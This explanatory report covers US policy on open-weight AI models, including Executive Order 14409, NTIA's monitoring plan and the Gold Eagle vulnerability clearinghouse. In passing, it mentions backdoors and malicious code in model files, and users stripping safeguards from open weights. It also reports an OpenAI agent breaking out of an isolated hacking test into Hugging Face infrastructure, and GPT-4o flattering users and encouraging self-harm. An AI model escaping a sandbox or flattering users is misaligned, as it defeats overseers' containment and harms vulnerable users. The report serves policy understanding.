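# Scanning and Coordination for Open-Source AI Models in US Cyber Policy

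## What does it mean to scan an open AI model?

Open AI models can be downloaded by anyone and run on their own computers. American companies use them in customer service, coding tools and delivery apps, and several federal agencies now help look for security problems in the models or the software around them. Officials often call this work "scanning", but the word covers activities that have little in common, and it is not always clear which one a speaker means.

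In July 2026, Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, told reporters that an executive order President Trump had signed the month before "also includes open-source scanning and deconfliction". Cairncross ran the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government until he lost the post in November, as Otto reported in *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (2026). His remark appeared in Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026), a story about AI models and competition with China, so readers could easily have concluded that the government was about to scan the models themselves.

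The order gives little support for that reading. In Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the president directs the Treasury secretary to form a clearinghouse that "coordinates and deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities". Neither the order nor the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains the words "open source". Deconflicting here means keeping several parties from scanning the same thing twice or getting in one another's way. A senior official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* said the aim was to avoid wasting resources on "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities".

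In July, officials mostly used "open source" to mean software. The White House (2026) credited "open-source software partners" with helping to build the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, and a senior official in CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* praised the people who maintain open-source tools. The meaning had shifted by August, when Cairncross said at the Black Hat security conference that he wanted American open source to become the world's preferred choice. He shared the stage with the head of Reflection AI, a company that had pitched the administration on a framework for open models. That setting suggests he meant AI models, and Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) interpreted his remark that way. Nextgov also noted that on the same day, the White House told developers its new voluntary testing program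 would exclude open-weight models.

The July remark was most likely a loose paraphrase of the order's clause on software, since "deconfliction" echoes the verb in the order. Whether anyone scans the models is a separate question that depends partly on what an open model consists of.

### What is open about an open model

A stored language model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers adjust the weights little by little during training, and they determine how the model responds to a given input. The Open Source Initiative, which publishes a widely used definition of open-source AI, counts three parts in a model: the architecture (the arrangement of the calculations), the parameters (including the weights), and the inference code that runs it. A programmer can easily open both the code and the weights, but only the code contains instructions a person can read, so the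 usual ways of finding bugs in a program do not work on the weights.

A model is open-weight when its developer publishes the weights. A closed model stays on servers that the developer controls, and customers send it requests. The Open Source Initiative calls a model open source only if the developer also releases the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Everyday usage is looser. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) uses "open models" for both open-weight and open-source models, and Microsoft's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a page in the company's cloud catalog, describes that Chinese open-weight model as "open-source".

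The usual argument for trusting open-source software is that outsiders can inspect it. In July 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and advises critical infrastructure, warned federal agencies not to extend that trust to AI. Its reason, as quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*, was that open-source licenses for AI do not require enough transparency for anyone to judge whether the product is trustworthy. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that CISA advises agencies that cannot see a model's training data and training process to treat it as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and apply stricter controls.

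### From developer to finished product

Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Training the model further, merging it with another or compressing it produces a derivative model. What happened to Kimi K2.5 shows how far a derivative can get from its source.

In January 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a derivative of its own Kimi-K2-Base that it had further trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text or image that models process. Developers of open models usually distribute them through a hosting site. The best known, Hugging Face, holds more than two million models, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) compares this ecosystem to the one programmers use to share software packages. Cloud catalogs such as Microsoft's also offer the same models. Hosting sites are also targets for attack. Nextgov reported that an OpenAI agent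 broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure in July 2026, during a test of its hacking ability that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated.

Weights do nothing until inference software loads them into memory, applies them to a user's request and returns the result. Some companies run this software themselves and others rent it. Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, accessed Kimi K2.5 through a platform hosted by Fireworks AI, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced in Willison (2026). *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* says that Fireworks AI supplied the inference layer across several clusters of machines while Anysphere trained its own version. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush explains that Anysphere first continued training Kimi K2.5 on data rich in code, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to make it better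 at long programming tasks.

Anysphere released the resulting model to Cursor's customers as Composer 2 without identifying the base model. Within hours, an independent developer found an internal identifier in Cursor's traffic that pointed to Kimi, and Anysphere then confirmed the model's origin. The following month, two House committees wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb about their use of Chinese models, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

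### Four activities under one name

Someone who set out to "scan" the chain from Moonshot to Cursor could do at least four different things.

| Activity | What someone examines | A positive result | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the surrounding software | Code of inference servers, libraries and other programs | A flaw that an attacker could use | The software's maintainers, then everyone who runs it |
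| Checking model files | The downloaded package, including any scripts that load it | Code that would run harmful commands | The hosting site or the person downloading |
| Testing capability | The running model's performance on set tasks | A high score, such as a working attack on a practice target | The developer before release; mainly defenders afterwards |
| Finding deployments | Inventories, company records, network traffic | A product that contains a particular model | The product's maker or its customers |

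Searching software for vulnerabilities is the oldest of these practices and has the most settled vocabulary. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something it should not. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a fix for the flaw. People who find a vulnerability normally tell those who can fix it before telling the public, so that a patch can be ready before attackers exploit the flaw. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. The public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog gives each known vulnerability a number so that everyone can refer to it the same way. CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, publishes a guide for projects that want to become one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department,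 runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity ratings and other details to CVE entries.

All of these processes depend on somebody writing a patch and others installing it. After attackers targeted a flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool, in 2021, CISA and private companies needed months to find and repair the affected products. CyberScoop attributes part of the difficulty to vendors that rely on open-source code but seldom document it. Finding vulnerabilities has since become much easier. The Insurance Journal (2026) reports that within two months of announcing its model Mythos, Anthropic had used it to find 6,202 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. According to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, finding flaws is often the easy part for defenders, while consistent patching remains an unsolved problem, particularly in open-source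 projects.

This kind of scanning applies to open models only through the programs around them, but it can find real problems there. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* reviews earlier research which found that language-model projects frequently depend on packages with known vulnerabilities. Patching an inference server protects whoever runs it, whichever model is loaded, but does not change the model's weights.

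A scan can also check the model's files. Some file formats store more than numbers, and when a program reconstructs the stored objects (deserialization), it may run instructions that an attacker has hidden among them. A repository can also include scripts that run when the model loads. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists both dangers, along with tampering in the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and in adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behavior without changing its base weights. If a check finds a problem, the host can simply remove the file, or the user can decline to load it. But these checks can miss a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a particular input is present, because a model can have one without any harmful code in its file.

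People who run capability tests give the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and measure how well it does, rather than looking for defects. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the agency's key role in the voluntary testing program. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, also tests models. Agencies can test open-weight models even if the voluntary program leaves them out, because anyone can download a released model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's China committee, reported that NIST had identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the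 most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Defenders can use such a result to learn what attackers can now do, but it gives software maintainers nothing to patch in the model.

Finding deployments matters when a test or file check turns up something bad in a model, because the people affected must first learn that they are using it. The outside developer who traced Composer 2 to Kimi found one such deployment, using a clue in the traffic that Anysphere could have removed. Payments are a poor guide to who uses a model. Airbnb told the House investigators that it runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers and has paid no Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of those versions helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day. Investigators learned of such uses through document requests and briefings, which are slow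 and reach only the firms they think to ask.

### Why release changes the problem

The developer of a closed model can act on a problem in every copy because it holds them all. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. According to The Record, the administration also relied on developer control in June 2026, when it made Anthropic take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline, before relenting some weeks later. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could have stopped its own service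 and a hosting site could have removed its files, but neither could have reached the copies already on other people's machines.

The developer of a closed model also sees incoming requests. It can ask customers who they are, watch for misuse and cut off accounts. Nobody can see all the requests made to an open model. A company that runs one on its own servers need not tell the developer, and it can switch off any filter that came with the download. It can also train the safeguards away, which the House committee estimates would cost a few thousand dollars in computing for Zhipu's model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tools to trace the origin of harmful models in circulation, on the ground that prevention alone will not be enough once the weights are public.

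Open-weight models are easier to examine in one respect, because researchers do not need the developer's permission and can look inside the model in ways that a closed service does not allow. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model near the frontier. If they find a problem, DeepSeek can publish a corrected version, but every company that has already built on R1 must hear about it and decide whether to switch.

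## How did open models enter US cyber policy?

Open models first received separate treatment in a presidential order partly because users can remove their safeguards. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.6 covered models whose weights are "widely available", for instance because someone has posted them on the internet. Biden wrote that such models could do a great deal for innovation but could also endanger security, for example if someone stripped out their safeguards. He imposed no restrictions in that section and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy. He assigned the work to the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's office for communications policy.

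The study covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A model could qualify if it enabled powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. Adding safeguards did not exclude a model from the definition.

Other parts of the order applied to open models without naming them. Section 4.2 required Commerce to make companies report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. Companies did not have to pass these tests. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with no exception for developers who planned to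 publish their weights. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*, a commentary in a newsletter on AI research, describes the Biden order as containing little about open models beyond this computing threshold. That description fits the duties on companies but leaves out the study.

The order also included a forerunner of the 2026 clearinghouse. In section 4.3, Biden gave the Defense and Homeland Security departments 180 days to complete pilot projects in which AI, such as large language models, would help find and fix vulnerabilities in government software. These pilots had no connection to the study of open weights, which was a different department's job. Scanning software with AI and setting policy on open models have mostly stayed separate since.

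### NTIA's plan for monitoring

NTIA requested public comments in February 2024 and received 332, according to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. In its *FACT SHEET* (2024), which announced its conclusions that July, the agency supported making the key components of powerful models widely available. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* describes the three approaches it considered: restricting the weights, accepting or promoting openness, and the one it chose, monitoring the models while building up the government's ability to respond.

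The argument was mostly about evidence. NTIA wrote in its *Recommendations* that too little was known about the marginal risk of open weights (the extra danger from making them widely available) to justify restrictions now or to rule them out forever. A ban would also have made this risk harder to assess, because researchers and regulators learn about open models by using them.

Under NTIA's monitoring program, the government would first collect evidence on specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, officials would then choose one or more warning signs, set a threshold for each and prepare possible responses. A sign could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings, or social, such as how many people had adopted a system. NTIA also wanted government or independent testers to audit the strongest closed models, because what closed models can do now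 is a good guide to what open ones will be able to do later.

Officials would then compare the signs with the thresholds. They would also track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models catching up. NTIA cared about this interval because restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open model, and the ability may be impossible to remove afterwards. A short runway would leave officials little time to agree on a response, even if their measurements were good.

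The last step was for the government to act if the risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits. It could forbid publication of certain weights, allow the public to use certain models only through a hosted service, or require hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. NTIA warned that such measures would heavily burden open-model developers and that their effectiveness would depend a good deal on other countries adopting similar rules. It often preferred interventions that didn't restrict the models themselves. If a model helped people make dangerous objects, for example, restricting the materials might work better.

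NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks, and that it lacked a good way to decide which models deserved attention. Biden's definition of a dual-use model referred to tens of billions of parameters, but Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion, beat the company's older 70-billion-parameter model on a number of benchmarks, so a rule based on size would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. NTIA wanted definitions that took account of measured abilities, and criteria for which models should be tested before their weights were published. The White House, however, left open-weight models out of its voluntary testing program in August 2026.

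### Promotion at home, suspicion of China

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Another order that month, excerpted in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, directed officials to identify actions taken under the Biden order that conflicted with the new policy and to suspend, revise or rescind them. NTIA had only recommended its monitoring program, and had done so in response to the order Trump revoked.

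The new administration set out its own position in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). One section of the plan encourages open-source and open-weight AI, partly for commercial reasons. The administration argued that startups can adapt open models without depending on a supplier, and that businesses with sensitive data can run them without sending the data away. It also had a geopolitical reason, since open models could become global standards and it wanted those standards to be American. It considered the decision to release a model openly "fundamentally up to the developer".

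To support open models, the administration recommended making computing power easier for startups and academics to obtain. It also gave NTIA the task of bringing people together to promote the use of open models by small and medium-sized businesses. A year earlier, the agency had been proposing thresholds for restricting these models. The government has continued to promote them. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* reports that the Energy Department invited outside contributions to a set of open-weight models, with the first deadlines in August 2026.

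The same plan also recommended two kinds of tests on foreign models, both led by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would check frontier models from China for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. It would also work with national security agencies to look for security vulnerabilities, including backdoors, in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy, and to assess how widely foreign systems had been adopted. The plan selects models for these tests by origin, so closed Chinese models are covered as well as open ones. American open models fall under its broader recommendation that CAISI evaluate frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers.

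The plan also called for a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about threats to AI. Agencies were to pass on known "AI vulnerabilities" to companies through existing channels for reporting software flaws. That term could cover a weakness in a model itself, open or closed. The administration used a narrower term when it ordered the clearinghouse a year later.

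Open models then disappeared from the policy text for a while. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), released on March 6, mentions neither open-source nor open-weight AI. The administration promised to secure the "AI technology stack", including data centers and models, and to "frustrate the spread of foreign AI platforms that censor, surveil, and mislead their users". It also wanted critical infrastructure to move away from adversary vendors. It is unclear how these promises apply to Airbnb's customized Qwen models, which come from China but arguably involve no foreign platform or vendor.

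An action plan might have settled such questions. The national cyber director had said one would accompany the strategy, but none appeared with it, according to *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, which analyzes policy for Congress. When the briefing was written, it was still unclear how the strategy would affect agencies' budgets and priorities.

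### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave more concrete instructions. He had planned to sign a stronger version about two weeks earlier but put it off amid worries about overregulation, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the drafts and identifies two notable changes. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful model before other trusted partners received it. The signed order allows up to 30 days, though some in the industry wanted only 14. It also adds the commerce secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

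The table lists the most relevant clauses, based on the Federal Register text. The deadlines fell 30 or 60 days after the signing.

| Clause | Who leads | Deadline (2026) | Task | Does the wording reach open models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(c) | Homeland Security, through CISA | July 2 | Issue directives and guidance on federal networks; widen access to defensive tools | Indirectly, when an agency runs one or uses one as a tool |
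| 2(d) | Treasury | July 2 | Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | The surrounding software, yes; the weights, probably not |
| 2(e) | Office of Management and Budget | July 2 | Look for grant money for "advanced AI vulnerability detection" | Perhaps, depending on what the phrase means |
| 3(a) | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA director designates models | August 1 | Create classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold | Yes, it covers AI models in general |
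| 3(b) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 | Design a voluntary program for early access | Only before release, if the developer takes part |
| 3(c) | None | None | Rule out section 3 as a basis for mandatory licensing | Yes, it mentions publication and distribution |

Section 2(c) mostly concerns the government's own networks. The order directed CISA to speed up the defense of civilian agencies' systems by using binding operational directives, which those agencies must follow. A directive could cover an open model that an agency runs, since the model is part of the agency's system. The clause also allows guidance such as CISA's July advice on treating opaque open models as proprietary software. CISA must also help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". An open model would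 suit some of them because they could run it without a developer's permission, but they would still need the computers and staff to use it.

Section 2(d) of the order created the clearinghouse that the administration later named Gold Eagle. Treasury leads it in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA, and companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse has to coordinate scanning, find and confirm vulnerabilities, decide which to fix first, and help distribute patches. These steps suit a flaw in an inference server much better than a backdoor in a model's weights. The order does not define "software", so Treasury could interpret the term to include weights, but the emphasis on patches suggests a narrower meaning.

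The order mentions only software vulnerabilities, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on July 9, describes the clearinghouse as a place to centralize information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats". A reader could take that to mean flaws in AI models.

The order's own wording is similarly ambiguous in section 2(e). "Advanced AI vulnerability detection" could mean using advanced AI to detect vulnerabilities or detecting vulnerabilities in advanced AI. The rest of section 2 favors the first reading. Under the second, a researcher developing ways to find backdoors in open weights could also qualify for a grant. Either way, the clause only requires the Office of Management and Budget to determine whether existing grant programs have suitable money. It does not create a new program or require any spending.

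### How section 3 treats released weights

Section 3 is about models that are unusually good at hacking. The Treasury secretary, the NSA and CISA must maintain a classified process for testing AI models and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA director applies that threshold and designates models after consulting other officials. The three consult others on all of this work, including the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

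As worded, this part applies to open models as much as closed ones. Nothing limits the tests to American models, unreleased models or models whose developers cooperate, so the NSA could download a Chinese open-weight model and designate it. The effect of designation is less clear, because it does not oblige the developer to do anything, hosting sites to remove the model or companies to stop using it. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they do not have to tell the people running the model.

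The early-access program in section 3(b) fits open models less well. A developer can ask whether a model "under development" meets the threshold, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. This assumes a staged release, first to the government, then to selected defenders, then perhaps to everyone else. An open-weight developer could follow the same stages and publish the weights last, but nobody can have early access once the weights are public. The 30 days also come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release, so the order does not guarantee defenders any particular amount of time before attackers can download a model.

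Section 3(c) gives open developers their clearest protection. Trump wrote that nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new AI models. "Publication" and "distribution" describe what an open-weight developer does when it posts a model and what a hosting site does afterwards. But the clause only governs the interpretation of section 3 and does not forbid licensing under other laws. The administration made Anthropic withdraw two models the same month, which shows that officials did not think the order set the limits of their powers.

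One part of the order applies to the use of open models without depending on anyone's cooperation. In section 4, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, whether they rented a closed model or downloaded an open one. But prosecution comes after the harm, and investigators have fewer records to work with when the attacker ran the model on a private machine.

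### What the order left unsettled

The Congressional Research Service found several gaps in the order. It leaves "covered frontier model" undefined until the agencies set their threshold through a classified process. It relies on money that Congress has already appropriated, and Treasury's 2027 budget request did not include specific funding for the clearinghouse. It is also unclear who will pay for the extra tools promised to states and local authorities, or which organizations will do technical work such as building the benchmarks. The order gives nobody a right to sue, so a company or hospital waiting for help could not use it to hold an agency to its deadline.

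The researchers also worried about the voluntary design. Important models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, if the agencies drew the criteria too narrowly, or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could also make those systems attractive to attackers. Open weights change these concerns somewhat. The government can test a published model even if its developer declines to take part, and attackers have no need to steal weights that are already public. But the government loses the chance to learn about a dangerous ability before everyone else has it, which is when NTIA thought restrictions could do the most good.

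Three days after signing the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which adds two relevant duties, according to the Congressional Research Service. National security agencies must ensure that any AI system they adopt is reliable, robust and controllable, a requirement that would also apply to open models. The defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director must also work with industry to improve the security of data centers and advanced AI technologies. That work could help closed developers protect their weights from theft, but it is less useful to developers that release their weights publicly.

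Trump appears not to have amended or replaced Executive Order 14409 by early December 2026. On September 29, however, he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the government now prefers "Super Intelligence" in official documents, so anyone searching federal documents for later rules on open models will need to try both terms.

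## How does the Gold Eagle clearinghouse work?

The Trump administration announced Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, as the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order had called for. By then, AI scanners were producing more bug reports than software maintainers could read, and different organizations were often running similar scanners on the same popular programs. Officials wanted one place to sort the reports. Gold Eagle is relevant to open models mainly because of the programs that load and serve them.

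The government has described Gold Eagle's goals in some detail but has only outlined its procedures. Most of the known procedures are part of an older CISA disclosure program that Gold Eagle feeds into.

### The July program and the August software

In July, "Gold Eagle" referred to a program housed at Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record. Officials said on the press call that it was already taking in and validating vulnerabilities. The White House said it had also begun to "coordinate scanning verifications" but did not explain the phrase. The administration did not name the participating companies, although Anthropic had said it would join, as Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch. Officials also planned to use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop.

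On August 14, CISA released a narrower tool, also called Gold Eagle, that helps sort incoming reports. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes it as an addition to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a reporting platform hosted by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and sponsored by CISA. The software takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE.

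Accounts of how to submit a flaw to Gold Eagle do not quite match. In July, reporters understood that anyone could do so through VINCE. In August, CISA presented Gold Eagle as a separate source of reports and told people to "continue to use VINCE" for traditional disclosure, as quoted in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Most likely, a researcher with one finding fills in the VINCE form, while an organization with hundreds of AI findings goes through Gold Eagle, which sorts them before any becomes a case.

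A new version of VINCE, called VINCE-NT, was due to launch on September 17, according to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. Anyone reporting to CISA would have to use it after November 17, while the CERT Coordination Center, the Software Engineering Institute's disclosure team, would keep the old portal for its own contacts. On November 30 the notice still described the launch as upcoming, so it is unclear whether the change happened on schedule. Several news reports from July call the platform "VINTS", probably a mishearing of "VINCE-NT" on the press call.

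### From report to patch

The table separates what officials have confirmed about each step from what they have left out.

| Step | Confirmed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Anyone can use VINCE; Gold Eagle adds a channel for AI findings in bulk | The format for bulk reports and most participants' names |
| Duplicate detection | The August software does this at scale | How it decides that two reports match |
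| Validation | The August software supports this too | How much people check, and how often errors get through |
| Ranking | Industry and government engineers do it together, with help from AI | The criteria |
| Contact with the maintainer | CISA's existing disclosure rules apply | How many cases the staff can handle |
| Patch | Officials promise help with fixing | Who writes the patch and who pays |
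| Distribution | Officials were building a secure system in July | Whether they finished it and who gets early warning |

A flaw in an inference server is easy to report through the VINCE form. The reporter gives the product's name and version, a technical description and, if possible, a proof of concept, which is a small demonstration that the flaw is real. The reporter also explains what an attacker would need beforehand and what the attacker would gain. Reporters can use a pseudonym and attach one file of up to 10 megabytes.

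The next step is to check for duplicates. CISA did this before Gold Eagle existed, with help from Idaho National Laboratory. Bean (2026), who leads the laboratory's disclosure team, explains in the presentation *Insights into the CVD Process* that analysts search existing CVE entries, old cases and past publications before they open a new case. Large numbers of AI reports make this search harder because two scanners can describe the same programming mistake differently, one as a crash and the other as a way to steal data. Software that compares only the wording would miss the match. Software that merges reports too readily could treat two separate flaws as one and leave the second unfixed.

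Somebody then has to confirm that the flaw exists, usually by running the proof of concept against the version named in the report. Experts disagree about how much help people need with this step. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the worry about false findings was "probably a bit outdated", since organizations using Mythos and similar models had become much better at filtering them out. Katie Moussouris, founder of the consultancy Luta Security, argues in the firm's *Gold Eagle* that validation is still largely human work, even at Anthropic. Both views can be true if experienced companies filter well but maintainers also get reports from people who barely check a scanner's findings.

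Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE will use automation and AI to analyze and rank reports before passing them to the CERT Coordination Center. Two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) found no guidance on how the government sets priorities. A single national ranking may not suit every organization. Luta Security points out that CISA's directive on which updates federal agencies should install first uses four criteria, and at least two of them depend on the organization applying them. For instance, an inference server behind a public chatbot needs a patch sooner than the same program on an isolated research machine.

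### What happens once a case is open

From this point, the process follows rules that predate Gold Eagle, which CISA describes on its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* web page. CISA and the vendor assess the flaw, develop a fix, give users time to install it and then publish. An analyst connects the reporter with the vendor and helps them communicate. If a vendor does not respond or refuses to set a reasonable date, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to make contact, whether or not a patch exists.

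That deadline puts useful pressure on a company that is ignoring a report. But when a volunteer wants to fix the flaw and has a hundred others waiting, publishing the details would mostly help attackers. CISA says "may", so its analysts can make allowances, but it has not explained how they will treat a maintainer whose backlog Gold Eagle helped to create.

The day after the launch, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain published advice for software suppliers that receive vulnerability reports. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) recommends that suppliers publish a policy on how to report flaws, promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and acknowledge reports promptly, for example within two or three business days. It also recommends that suppliers let the researcher test the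 proposed fix, then look for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the code. The agencies discourage fixing flaws without disclosing them, because users are less likely to install an update if they don't know its purpose.

The agencies concede in a footnote that expectations vary for open-source maintainers. A project without the staff to meet them can use an intermediary such as CISA, which can handle the correspondence and assign CVE numbers. But the advice leaves out the international standard for investigating and repairing a flaw after a report arrives, an omission Luta Security has criticized. The company's founder, Katie Moussouris, co-wrote that standard and so has a stake, but the standard does cover the stage where most of the work is.

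Officials have not made clear who will write the patches, which is the largest gap in their account. On the July call, an official told The Record that a team of industry and government engineers would "triage, prioritize, and fix" vulnerabilities. That could mean writing code for maintainers, advising them or only tracking progress. Even if the engineers write a patch, the project's maintainers still have to review and release it, and they will be responsible if it breaks something.

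Distribution has two parts. Before publication, a few organizations may need a warning to prepare, and the system for sending these warnings without leaks was still being built in July. After publication, everyone else relies on the CVE entry, an advisory and the National Vulnerability Database. In August, NIST opened a 60-day request for information on rebuilding the database, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. A faster clearinghouse will help less if the public records that companies' scanning tools depend on arrive late.

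### An invented case with three scanners

The following case and its numbers are made up. Two volunteers maintain Tarn, a program that loads open weights and answers requests over the internet. A bug in how Tarn reads images lets anyone who uploads a specially prepared picture run commands on the server. In the same week, a bank, an AI developer and a university laboratory each run an AI scanner over Tarn's code, and all three find the bug.

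Without deconfliction, the volunteers get three reports. The bank describes a crash, the developer sends a working attack and the university points to a suspicious line of code. The volunteers spend four hours on each report before they realize that all three concern one flaw. They need another ten hours to write and test a patch, for a total of 22. The university intends to publish after 30 days and the others after 90, so the volunteers have to finish within 30 days or negotiate a later date. If two finders request CVE numbers separately, users may see two entries and wonder whether one patch covers both.

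Gold Eagle could help at two points. If the three organizations shared their plans beforehand, one could scan Tarn while the others examined different programs. If all three had already scanned Tarn, Gold Eagle could merge their reports, test the attack and send the volunteers a single case with one agreed publication date. The volunteers might then spend an hour confirming it and the same ten hours on the patch, which would cut their total from 22 hours to 11. They would save time only on reading reports, and every company that runs Tarn would still have to install the new version.

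The benefit shrinks if the university never joins. The volunteers then receive two reports instead of three and still face the 30-day deadline. Sending scanners elsewhere also has a drawback, because different AI models detect different flaws and the one assigned to Tarn might have missed the mistake. Gold Eagle should record how many reports it merged. If three organizations found a flaw in one week, an attacker could probably find it too, which is a reason to give it higher priority.

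### How many of the flaws get fixed?

Anthropic's own figures show how far repair can fall behind discovery. The company used Mythos to find 6,202 serious flaws in two months. According to Luta Security, Anthropic's public dashboard in July showed nearly 1,600 valid bugs reported to maintainers, of which 97, or about 6 percent, had patches.

The 6,202 total counts what the model found at the top two severity levels, while the smaller total counts bugs that people had validated and reported. Even if every reported bug came from the larger group, the reported bugs would make up only about a quarter of it, and the patched ones less than 2 percent. The number of patches is also uncertain. Luta Security writes in the same passage that the dashboard had shown 27 fixes since May 22, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 97. Some maintainers may have fixed bugs without the dashboard recording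 it, so the true share could well be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the general picture that few of the findings have been patched.

Attackers, who face no such queue, can use AI to turn a newly discovered vulnerability into a working exploit within minutes, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches were arriving an average of seven days after exploits. Users then take more time to install the patches. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, a security practitioner named Krell notes that CISA's catalog of flaws known to be under attack has more than 1,600 entries and that federal agencies are missing its mandatory deadlines. Krell doubts that better coordination can do much about the shortage of engineers and of time to take systems offline for repairs.

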